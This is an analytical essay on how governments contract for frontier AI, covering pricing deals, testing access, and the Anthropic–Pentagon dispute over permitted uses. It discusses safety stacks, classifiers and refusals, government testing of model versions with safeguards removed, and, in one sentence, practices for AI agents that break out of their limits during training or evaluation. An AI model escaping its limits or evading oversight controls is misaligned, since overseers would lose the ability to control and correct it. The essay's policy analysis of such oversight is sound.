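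Even a target that is easy to measure can be a bad one. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document that listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables and described them as having "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon's interest is understandable, because a model that declines legitimate military questions serves soldiers poorly. But the cheapest way for a developer to lower refusals is to remove safeguards, so a contract that rewarded only a low refusal rate would reward the developer for removing them.

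OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. It told The Intercept that the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase.

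It also matters who does the testing. The Pentagon's agreements have developers forecast the risks of their own next models, on the grounds that they see new capabilities first. Khlaaf told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and favour risks that make the companies look good, and she called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A developer's forecast is useful as a warning of what to look for, but it is a poor basis for releasing the next payment.

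### Rewarding past performance

An agency that cannot define good work precisely enough to price it may still be able to recognise it afterwards and favour the supplier in the next competition. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied how ACEA, a large Italian utility, did this with the local contractors it hires for some of its works. ACEA had traditionally given each job to the cheapest bidder, according to a later version of the research under the same title (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023). In 2007 it began rating its contractors on safety and quality, and announced that the ratings would count in future awards.

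Andreyanov and colleagues give the scoring rule as *s* = *α* × discount + (1 − *α*) × *RI*. The discount is how far the bidder cuts the price, *RI* is a reputation index equal to the bidder's average performance over the past year, and *α* is the weight on price. In an invented example, both measures run from 0 to 100 and *α* is 0.7. A careful firm with a reputation of 90 offers a 20% discount and scores 14 + 27 = 41. A careless firm with a reputation of 30 offers a 30% discount and scores 21 + 9 = 30. The careful firm wins despite its higher price, and the careless firm would need a discount of about 46% to beat it.

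Decarolis and colleagues report that compliance with the parameters ACEA audited rose from 25% before the change to 90% afterwards. *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, another version of the study, counts 136 parameters and puts the later figure at 80%. Compliance rose for every parameter and every supplier, and it rose most for the parameters that the announced formula weighted more heavily. This suggests that the existing contractors had known how to do the work properly but had chosen not to. Decarolis and colleagues conclude much the same, naming the main cause as supplier moral hazard, the temptation to skimp when the buyer won't notice or can't punish it.

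The prices ACEA paid did not change significantly overall. Decarolis and colleagues found some evidence that bids fell just after the announcement, when contractors wanted to win jobs to earn a rating, and rose once they had built a good reputation. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that, even on the highest estimate of that increase, the policy cost less than the lowest estimate of its benefit from fewer fatal worksite accidents. Andreyanov and colleagues conclude that the improvement cost the buyer virtually nothing.

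This evidence comes from one company and mostly compares before and after, so other changes at ACEA could account for part of the effect. The method would also be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. ACEA held many auctions among many firms and could repeatedly check similar worksites. Only a few developers can supply a frontier model, they win large agreements at long intervals, and last year's rating may describe a model the developer has since replaced. Ratings would probably work better for conduct that carries over from one model to the next, such as how quickly a developer repairs faults, whether it gives notice of changes, and whether the agency's own tests confirm its claims.

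### The one-dollar offers

Holdbacks, credits and metered bills depend on the agency paying enough to withhold something. That stopped being true for much of the civilian government in August 2025, when GSA, under OneGov, offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 per agency and, days later, a year of Google's Gemini for $0.47 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). A 10% holdback on a $1 agreement is ten cents. In September xAI offered Grok for $0.42 until March 2027, which GSA advertised as the lowest price and longest duration so far (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*).

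The prices also alarmed companies that could not match them. Ask Sage, whose platform already gave military commands access to AI models, filed a protest on 15 August 2025 with the Government Accountability Office, the congressional agency that hears complaints about federal contracts. The protest did not stop the programme. Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers by May 2026, and the ChatGPT deal ran until the end of September.

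FAR 3.501, part of the federal purchasing rules, defines "buying-in" as offering a price below expected costs while planning either to raise the contract amount after the award or to win follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The rule does not forbid low offers, but it directs contracting officers to keep the supplier from recovering its losses in those ways, for instance by getting a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as practical, or priced options for later purchases. For a one-dollar chat licence agreed in August 2025, that would have meant setting the October 2026 price in the original agreement.

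The developers surely lost money on the licences themselves, but their plans for recovering it are harder to establish. Shadid, interpreting their motives from the outside, argues in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that they wanted a foothold in government, and compares them with Palantir and SpaceX, which began with cheap pilots and went on to large federal contracts.

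Tillipman applied the argument to the buyer's side, contending in March 2026 that the low price makes adoption look almost risk-free, while the drawbacks appear later, in daily operations and in a weaker bargaining position at renewal. The lock-in she describes comes mostly from habit. Agencies could switch to another chat service without rebuilding much software, but their staff would have to give up saved projects and routines developed over months. She told an audience in August that she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account. In the paper, as quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and urged agencies to secure terms before the promotional period ended.

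A month before that deadline, agencies still had little information for planning. FedScoop found that, according to the Gemini page at Carahsoft, a distributor of government software, customers had to renew at a per-user price. OpenAI's page listed tiers based on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave an end date for access but no renewal terms. Greg Barbaccia, the outgoing federal chief information officer, had said in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1, but expected developers to justify their new prices with usage data from the trial. That data would help the government plan its budget and would also show each developer which agencies had come to rely on its model.

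Acting commissioner Laura Stanton defended GSA's offers by saying that agencies wanted to try the tools before committing to a lengthy purchase. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said the deals had been "tremendous in order to really prove value", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). In the same report, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts elsewhere, but conceded that prices would "eventually increase".

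The other argument is savings. GSA estimates that the AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA does not explain the calculation in its release, but agencies could hardly have saved that much unless they would otherwise have bought licences at commercial prices for nearly everyone. Many would have bought a few thousand, or none. OpenAI counts over a million government users across federal, state and local bodies, so many of the 3.5 million may have had access to ChatGPT without using it. The trial argument is stronger, provided that agencies recorded what the tools did for them and kept a second supplier in use.

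### From a dollar to a meter

FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* describes the deal as the successor to OpenAI's one-dollar arrangement. The new deal took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Agencies get 50% off metered use with no minimum commitment, and OpenAI waives its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments also qualify. The agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms for protecting government data.

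Other developers have changed their offers at different speeds. GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, lists Claude at 40% off tokens until January 2029. Claude had returned to the list after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Google's Gemini offer was also due to expire in September, but GSA now lists it at the same $0.47 until February 2027. Grok remains at $0.42 and the search service Perplexity at $0.25, both until March 2027.

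For example, an agency with 10,000 employees paid OpenAI $1 under the old deal, but under the new one its cost depends on use. The table shows its cost at three assumed levels of use, valued at OpenAI's standard rates. The last column shows a year in which both the discount and the waiver have lapsed and the licence still costs $15 a month.

| Use per employee per month, at standard rates | Old deal, per year | New deal, per year | After the discounts end, per year |
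|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | $300,000 | $2.4 million |
| $20 | $1 | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |
| $50 | $1 | $3.0 million | $7.8 million |

The licence waiver alone saves this agency $1.8 million a year. If the fee returned, the bill for light users would rise eightfold, compared with 2.6-fold for the heaviest users in the table. If the agency bought the same amount of use from Anthropic at equal standard rates, the 40% discount would bring its yearly bill to between $360,000 and $3.6 million before other fees.

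These renewals count against the strongest version of the lock-in argument. While several developers were still competing to supply the same government employees, OpenAI and Anthropic renewed at large discounts, and Google kept its nominal price. GSA also got its data terms into the OpenAI agreement, so it still had some power to add non-price conditions. The argument may still prove right later, because the new discounts also end, and by then staff will have used the tools for three years or more.

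Paying by usage restores some of the pressure on developers to perform that the one-dollar deals removed. An agency that finds ChatGPT's answers getting worse can move its work to another model the next day and stop paying OpenAI. To switch that quickly, it needs a second model that has already passed its security checks, and staff who know how to use it. An agency that pays by usage also needs to monitor how much it uses, and GSA advises agencies to set limits.

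A 50% discount fixes only the agency's share of a rate that OpenAI sets, although GSA describes the new pricing as stable. Agencies would benefit automatically if OpenAI cut its standard rate, but if it doubled the rate, they would pay what other customers pay today, unless the agreement contains a cap that neither side has announced. The OpenAI and Anthropic discounts also expire within weeks of each other, around the change of presidential term in January 2029. To avoid negotiating under that deadline, an agency could ask now for a maximum rate for 2029, while it has no spending commitment and can still try Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar.

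## What access does each side get under the contract?

A low price is worth less to an agency if it covers only last year's model. Agencies therefore bargain over which models they can use and how soon, and sometimes over advance notice of the next model's capabilities or time with its engineers. Developers want access too, and a government can offer them test data from real work, threat briefings, security clearances for their staff and an early look at what it plans to buy. Many of these things cost little to provide and are unavailable elsewhere, so both sides can gain from exchanging them even when the price is fixed.

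### What the Pentagon and four developers exchange

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the most detailed public record of such a swap. The Intercept obtained the 400-odd pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that works in both directions.

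The developers agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. Google also agreed to give briefings, some in classified settings, on how US adversaries use AI.

In return, the companies may receive benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI adoption. The stated purpose of the mission briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies", so they could influence models that the companies also sell to other customers. CDAO presented this as a benefit when it announced the awards, saying the awards would help the companies understand national security needs.

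The developers' commitment is firmer than the government's. As The Intercept describes the provision, the developers pledged to provide their briefings, while the government approved them to receive information that "could include" the items on its list. A developer counting on a particular dataset would want a stronger promise.

Knowledge of the Pentagon's adoption plans may be the most valuable thing a developer gets, because it shows which products the military will want next. The four companies also have a conflict of interest, because they advise the Pentagon on its strategy for using the kind of product they sell. Ordinary federal purchasing rules require officials to watch for such conflicts, but an other transaction agreement needs its own clause to require this.

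Sharing benchmark datasets also makes them less useful as tests, since developers can train on them. The Pentagon could give developers half of each dataset and keep the rest for its own tests. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, launched a testbed that scores models on data the agency does not share, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

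Anthropic said in 2025 that it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on military material. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that unauthorised people may be able to extract some of that material by studying the model's answers. A model trained on secret files therefore needs roughly the same protection as the files.

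OpenAI's February 2026 amendment also covers access to people. The engineers OpenAI embeds with the military can go to combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field, and to units in the theatre of war. Soldiers get help from people who know the model well, and OpenAI learns firsthand where the model fails. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together.

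The record has large gaps. The government blacked out the later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. By September 2026, it had released only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, not Google's or xAI's. The Pentagon now calls at least one of the released papers (the one with the disputed phrase about refusals) a draft, although The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. The papers are good evidence of what kinds of things the two sides agreed to share, but much weaker evidence of how much they shared, because The Intercept reports no figures for the number of briefings or the amount of data.

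An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "We do not share our model weights." The other three companies did not respond. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said that sharing weights would be "a big deal" because the government could then do far more than use the model. It could test the model without the developer watching, modify it, or keep it running after the agreement ended, if its licence allowed this. Without the weights, the government loses access when the developer's service ends.

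The Pentagon has another way to get models that it can hold itself. In May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies for AI on classified networks, including two that make open models, the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Reflection. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had called open models a priority because they would give the U.S. an alternative to China's. An agency that chooses an open model probably gives up some capability in return for control over it.

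### The 30-day target for new models

A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth calls for the department to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), treats it as an express directive to set up a delivery schedule with vendors.

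The directive is an order to the Pentagon's AI office, so it binds a developer only if officials write it into an agreement. Officials can also use it to score bids, which would reward the companies that deliver fastest. The target is ambitious because the same memorandum calls for leading models at every classification level for three million military and civilian staff.

The government may cause much of the delay itself. Suppose a developer delivers a model to the Pentagon ten days after releasing it, and security officials then take 45 days to approve it for a classified network. The model goes into use 55 days after its release, but the developer caused only ten days of that delay. If the agreement penalised the developer for missing the 30-day target, the developer would charge more to cover a risk it can't control. A better clause would give the developer ten days to deliver the model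 and the Pentagon twenty days to approve it. The memorandum also provides for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to speed up the government's part by waiving requirements not set by statute.

Thirty days is also little time for testing. The accuracy test on 2,000 disability claims described earlier would take 500 hours of expert work, or about three people working full time for the month, and it would cover only one task. Hegseth accepted this kind of risk, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Khlaaf had objected in 2025 that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon appeared to have spent before making the four awards.

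An agency may also want to keep an older model for a while. Its staff may have built and checked their procedures around that version, and a replacement that does better on average can still do worse on a particular form. A right to run the old version for, say, six months after the new one arrives would let the agency compare the two on its own cases. The developer would have to keep both versions running, so it would reasonably ask for something in return.

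Outsiders can't tell whether the May 2026 agreements contain the 30-day term. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for systems that hold classified information, but SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear even which products the companies would supply.

### Testing access without payment

Governments also get access to new models through testing agreements, under which a developer lets government experts examine a model without a purchase. In the United States, a small centre within NIST, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does this work. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and has renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

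The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These provide for tests before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A test of the ordinary product mostly measures how well its refusals work. To find out whether a model could plan a cyberattack for someone who got past the refusals, testers need a version without them.

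The centre's position has weakened since then. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

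The public can still learn some lessons from testing when the results for particular models stay secret. In October 2026 the centre and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their limits during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices draw on the centre's experience of testing frontier models.

The White House has built a second channel for access, a voluntary framework under which developers disclose advanced models and submit them for review before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had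 still not published it in September.

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It then sued four federal bodies for faster disclosure of the government's AI rules in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Until the framework is public, outsiders can't judge what the companies have promised or what they get in return.

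Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with both companies and with Google DeepMind in 2025. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain.

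Under the newest American arrangement, private auditors, rather than government testers, get access. Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Developers can dispense with outside evaluators or limit what they see, the Associated Press notes, so an official who relies on such an audit knows only what the developer chose to show.

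### What a paid contract could add

A paid contract could make testing access mandatory. It could fix how long the access lasts, so that a change of administration or company leadership does not reopen the terms, and specify which models it covers, when the developer must hand them over and with which safeguards removed. It could also set a remedy if the developer delivers a model late or not at all.

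The cost of such a duty depends heavily on timing. If a developer loses $2 million for each day it postpones a launch, an agency that insists on 30 days with the finished model would cost it $60 million. If the agency instead tested a nearly finished version while the developer ran its own checks, the launch would not have to wait, and the cost might be $500,000 in staff time. The testers would learn somewhat less, because the developer could still change the model before release. They could address this by repeating their most important tests on the final version in the last few days before launch.

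A testing fee alone would be a weak remedy. If the American centre divided its whole budget among the five developers it has agreements with, each would get $2 million a year. A developer that stood to lose $60 million from a delay would give up the fee. The government would have more influence if it made testing a condition of a large purchase, so that a developer that withheld a model also risked losing new orders.

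One drawback is that a developer that could lose a big contract over a bad result has more reason to prepare a version that does well on the test and less reason to volunteer its concerns. Voluntary testing probably encourages more candour, at least from developers that want the government's expertise. One compromise would be to make payment depend on whether the developer hands over the model for testing, and not on what the testers find.

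Contracts can also require advance warning, which lets an agency prepare before there is a model to test. The Pentagon's four agreements do this through forecasts and briefings. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes a planned working group in which developers, cloud companies and Pentagon officials will discuss emerging capabilities. Developers can easily join such a group, but they are unlikely to reveal their plans in front of rivals. Officials would learn more if developers had to warn the government privately, for example 60 days before releasing a model that passes a set threshold for hacking ability.

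### When the developer holds the scarce model

In 2026 Anthropic limited who could use its model Claude Mythos, and OpenAI limited who could use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Models like these can find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. A government with old computer systems to protect has good reason to want such a model before its adversaries have anything similar.

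A right to each new model within 30 days of public release does not help the government if the developer never releases a restricted model publicly. The government could instead ask for access as soon as the developer supplies the model to any other outside customer. The developer would give up little, since by then it has already decided to trust someone outside the company. It would still want to control how many officials use the model and on which networks, because every additional user makes a leak more likely.

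Scarcity also raises the price, because a buyer with no comparable alternative has less bargaining power. A government that needs the model immediately may have to pay the higher price, but it can sign a short-term agreement and renegotiate when other developers catch up. The developer may prefer to receive classified information about threats or faster clearances for its staff in place of part of the payment.

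Governments outside the United States can offer less of this to American developers. Britain has sought early access since the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In exchange, it mainly offers skilled testing. The British institute can find dangerous abilities that a developer's own staff missed, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate even if the government buys nothing. But permission to test a restricted model does not allow a health service or a power company to use it to find flaws in its own systems. A government that wants that use has to negotiate it separately and will probably have to pay.

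## Who decides what the government may use the model for?

An agency can have the newest model on its own network and still lack permission to use it for a particular job. The contract mainly determines which uses are permitted, but the developer can also make the model refuse requests that the contract allows. These limits rarely affect drafting and summarising, but they become important when officials believe a use is legal and valuable and the developer objects to it.

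### Three designs for permitted use

When the developer's acceptable use policy governs, the developer decides the hard cases. Officials can ask for an exception, but if they go ahead without one, they breach the contract, even if the use is legal. A new law that permits more surveillance does not change the policy. The developer can change it, however, and developers have done so in the military's favour. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance a year later. A government and a developer can make the limits more stable by writing them into the contract, so that neither can change them alone.

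When a contract permits any lawful use, the government's own lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, and the developer has no say. A court could overrule the lawyers, but only if someone with the right to sue learns of the use, which is unlikely in secret work. If Congress later legalizes a new use, the contract immediately permits it too, at the price the developer agreed to before it knew of that use.

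The contract can also allow any lawful use while leaving the developer in control of deployment. The developer then chooses where the model runs and what its safety stack blocks. The safety stack is the set of refusals, monitoring and classifiers (programs that check requests or answers and block or flag some of them) around a model. Government lawyers decide what officials may ask for, but the developer can still block those requests. If the two disagree, the outcome depends on whether the contract requires the developer to lift a block on a lawful use.

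| Design | Who decides a hard case | What happens if the law becomes more permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's policy governs | The developer | The limit stays until the developer changes its policy |
| Any lawful use governs | The government's lawyers, and occasionally a court | Officials may do more at once |
| Any lawful use, with developer control of deployment | The government's lawyers on paper, and the developer in practice unless it must lift blocks on request | Officials may ask for more, but the model may still refuse |

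### From the January memorandum to the February deadline

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted military use of Claude through both contract terms and safeguards built into the model. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, gives more detail, but it sides with Anthropic and relies partly on unnamed private sources. According to thezvi, Anthropic built a special version for classified networks, Claude Gov, with trained refusals and separate classifiers, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor the queries. The account doesn't specify how much of this the contract guaranteed and how much the Pentagon simply tolerated.

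Secretary Hegseth changed the Pentagon's position in a strategy memorandum of January 2026. The memorandum, as quoted by longform.social, called for "any lawful use" language in contracts and for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon then pressed Anthropic to revise its agreement.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand that Anthropic allow use of its model for all lawful purposes "a simple, commonsense request". He said Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Common Dreams also quoted him as saying that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". His argument was about who decides how the model is used, so it would apply even if the Pentagon planned neither of the disputed uses. OpenAI later reported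 that Pentagon officials had told it they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not intend to carry it out.

Anthropic's chief executive answered on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he asked for two exceptions to lawful use: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

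On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model can combine these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". On weapons, he objected that current models are "simply not reliable enough". He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

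An exception based on reliability could expire when the technology improves. For example, the two sides could have agreed to lift the weapons exception once a model passed a certain test. The surveillance exception was harder to settle this way, since a better model would make Amodei's concern more serious.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate it a supply chain risk, and force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic kept negotiating but said the Pentagon's newest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either exception.

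If thezvi's sources are right, much of the trouble was over the phrase "as appropriate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted the department to affirm that it would keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers feared that officials could escape the commitment by deciding that an override was not appropriate. Late in the talks the Pentagon offered to drop most uses of the phrase. Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that governs electronic spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. But the Pentagon still insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, and Anthropic still refused. This account fits the emphasis on purchased data in Amodei's public statement, but nobody has published the drafts.

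The deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February passed without an agreement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. OpenAI had started negotiating only that Wednesday, by thezvi's account. An appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

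The public statements on both sides concerned wording and threats, not money. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to Anthropic's agreement, so changing the price could hardly have compensated Anthropic for giving up either exception. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If so, the extra permission mattered little to the Pentagon's daily use, and the Pentagon was fighting for future uses or for the principle.

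### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its agreement on 28 February and some additions on 2 March. It announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

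The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last two conditions could limit the permission considerably or hardly at all. OpenAI does not define them in the text it published, and the Pentagon presumably sets its own operational requirements.

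The clause on weapons is narrower than the limit OpenAI announced. It stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the directive calls for an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. Likewise, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same authorities.

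Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". Anthropic had asked for human oversight. A commander can take responsibility for a strike after a machine has carried it out, but The Decoder interprets oversight to mean that a person takes part before the weapon fires.

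#### The dated directive

OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that its limits would survive a later change in the law. If the full text supports this, the term is valuable, because it would protect OpenAI from the main weakness of an "any lawful use" standard, which is that the law can change. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, found only limited support in the published excerpt. The reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. A reader would need the full text to confirm whether the contract adopts the rules as they stood on a certain day or as later amended.

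Another problem is that the date is in the sentence requiring tests of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a looser policy next year would loosen the limit too. The surveillance laws have years attached, such as the National Security Act of 1947, but those years are part of the laws' names, so nobody would read the reference to the FISA of 1978 as excluding later amendments.

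#### Surveillance and the March additions

The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" only to the extent that existing authorities bar it. Data that a company sells openly may not count as private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the wording did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, the practice Amodei had singled out.

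The March additions address this gap by stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also record that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that officials come across while looking for something else. Even so, this is a real concession from a department that a few days earlier had refused to let a company set its terms.

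Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sentences OpenAI published do not contain this exclusion. The Intercept (2026) noted that, without seeing the contract, outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusion was binding. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a questioner that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". She added that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

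#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers inside drones. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server without human involvement. The objection seems right, but such a drone would be useless whenever an enemy jammed its connection, so the restriction does exclude some weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only term made no difference because its models would always run in the cloud.

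Cloud deployment helps more with monitoring. A developer that runs the service can update its classifiers and perhaps see how officials use the model, which it could not do with a copy inside a weapon. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

#### The safety stack and the cleared staff

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models without safeguards. This could be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the safety stack can block a use before it happens, while a contractual ban only provides a remedy afterwards. But OpenAI only paraphrases this term, whereas it quotes the contract's clauses on use. Tillipman asks whether the permission for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's discretion would control if the safety stack blocked a lawful request. The public cannot answer that from the published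 clauses.

According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over wording because both apparently believed that a developer that had agreed to all lawful use could not legally build a system to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. To block such a use, the developer would need a clause prohibiting it. If they were right, OpenAI's discretion is much weaker than the company suggests. The March additions would then give OpenAI grounds to block domestic surveillance, as well as a promise that it won't happen.

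OpenAI embeds engineers with security clearances with the military, and it says that cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop". They may notice a misuse that a classifier misses, but nothing in the published terms gives them the power to stop it. The 27 February amendment that The Intercept obtained has a "System Oversight" section that might explain who can see what and who can intervene, but the government blacked out all of it.

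### Does OpenAI's agreement give the same protection?

Tillipman separates a restriction's scope, meaning the uses the contract forbids, from its enforceability, meaning what the developer can do if the government goes ahead anyway. A clause that only repeats the law forbids nothing new, but it can give the developer a remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating other people's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But if its contract requires compliance with the amendment, OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach, and it says it could then terminate the contract.

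Anthropic asked for broader limits than OpenAI did. Its exceptions would have barred some uses even if the government considered them lawful, while OpenAI's original clauses, as published, gave OpenAI no comparable right. The March additions narrow the difference on surveillance, because current law allows intelligence agencies to analyse commercial data on Americans. The difference on weapons remains, because OpenAI's clause applies only where the Pentagon's policy requires human control.

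OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. A broad prohibition is of little use to a developer that can't see what officials do, and OpenAI says its cloud service, classifiers and staff let it monitor use and intervene. Mulligan similarly told critics that people who distrust the government's reading of the law have no reason to trust the government to honour Anthropic's restrictions either. This is partly right, because officials would have had to interpret Anthropic's terms too, and "mass domestic surveillance" has no standard definition in American law. But a specific exclusion leaves officials less to interpret, and they can't defend a forbidden use merely by showing that it is legal.

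If thezvi is right, Anthropic also had classifiers, refusals and engineers, so these would not set OpenAI's agreement apart unless OpenAI's contract protects them better. OpenAI was poorly placed to compare the two agreements because it thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic, and Altman said he did not know the details of what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. The published text therefore doesn't support OpenAI's claim that its agreement offers better protection than Anthropic's, although unpublished provisions might.

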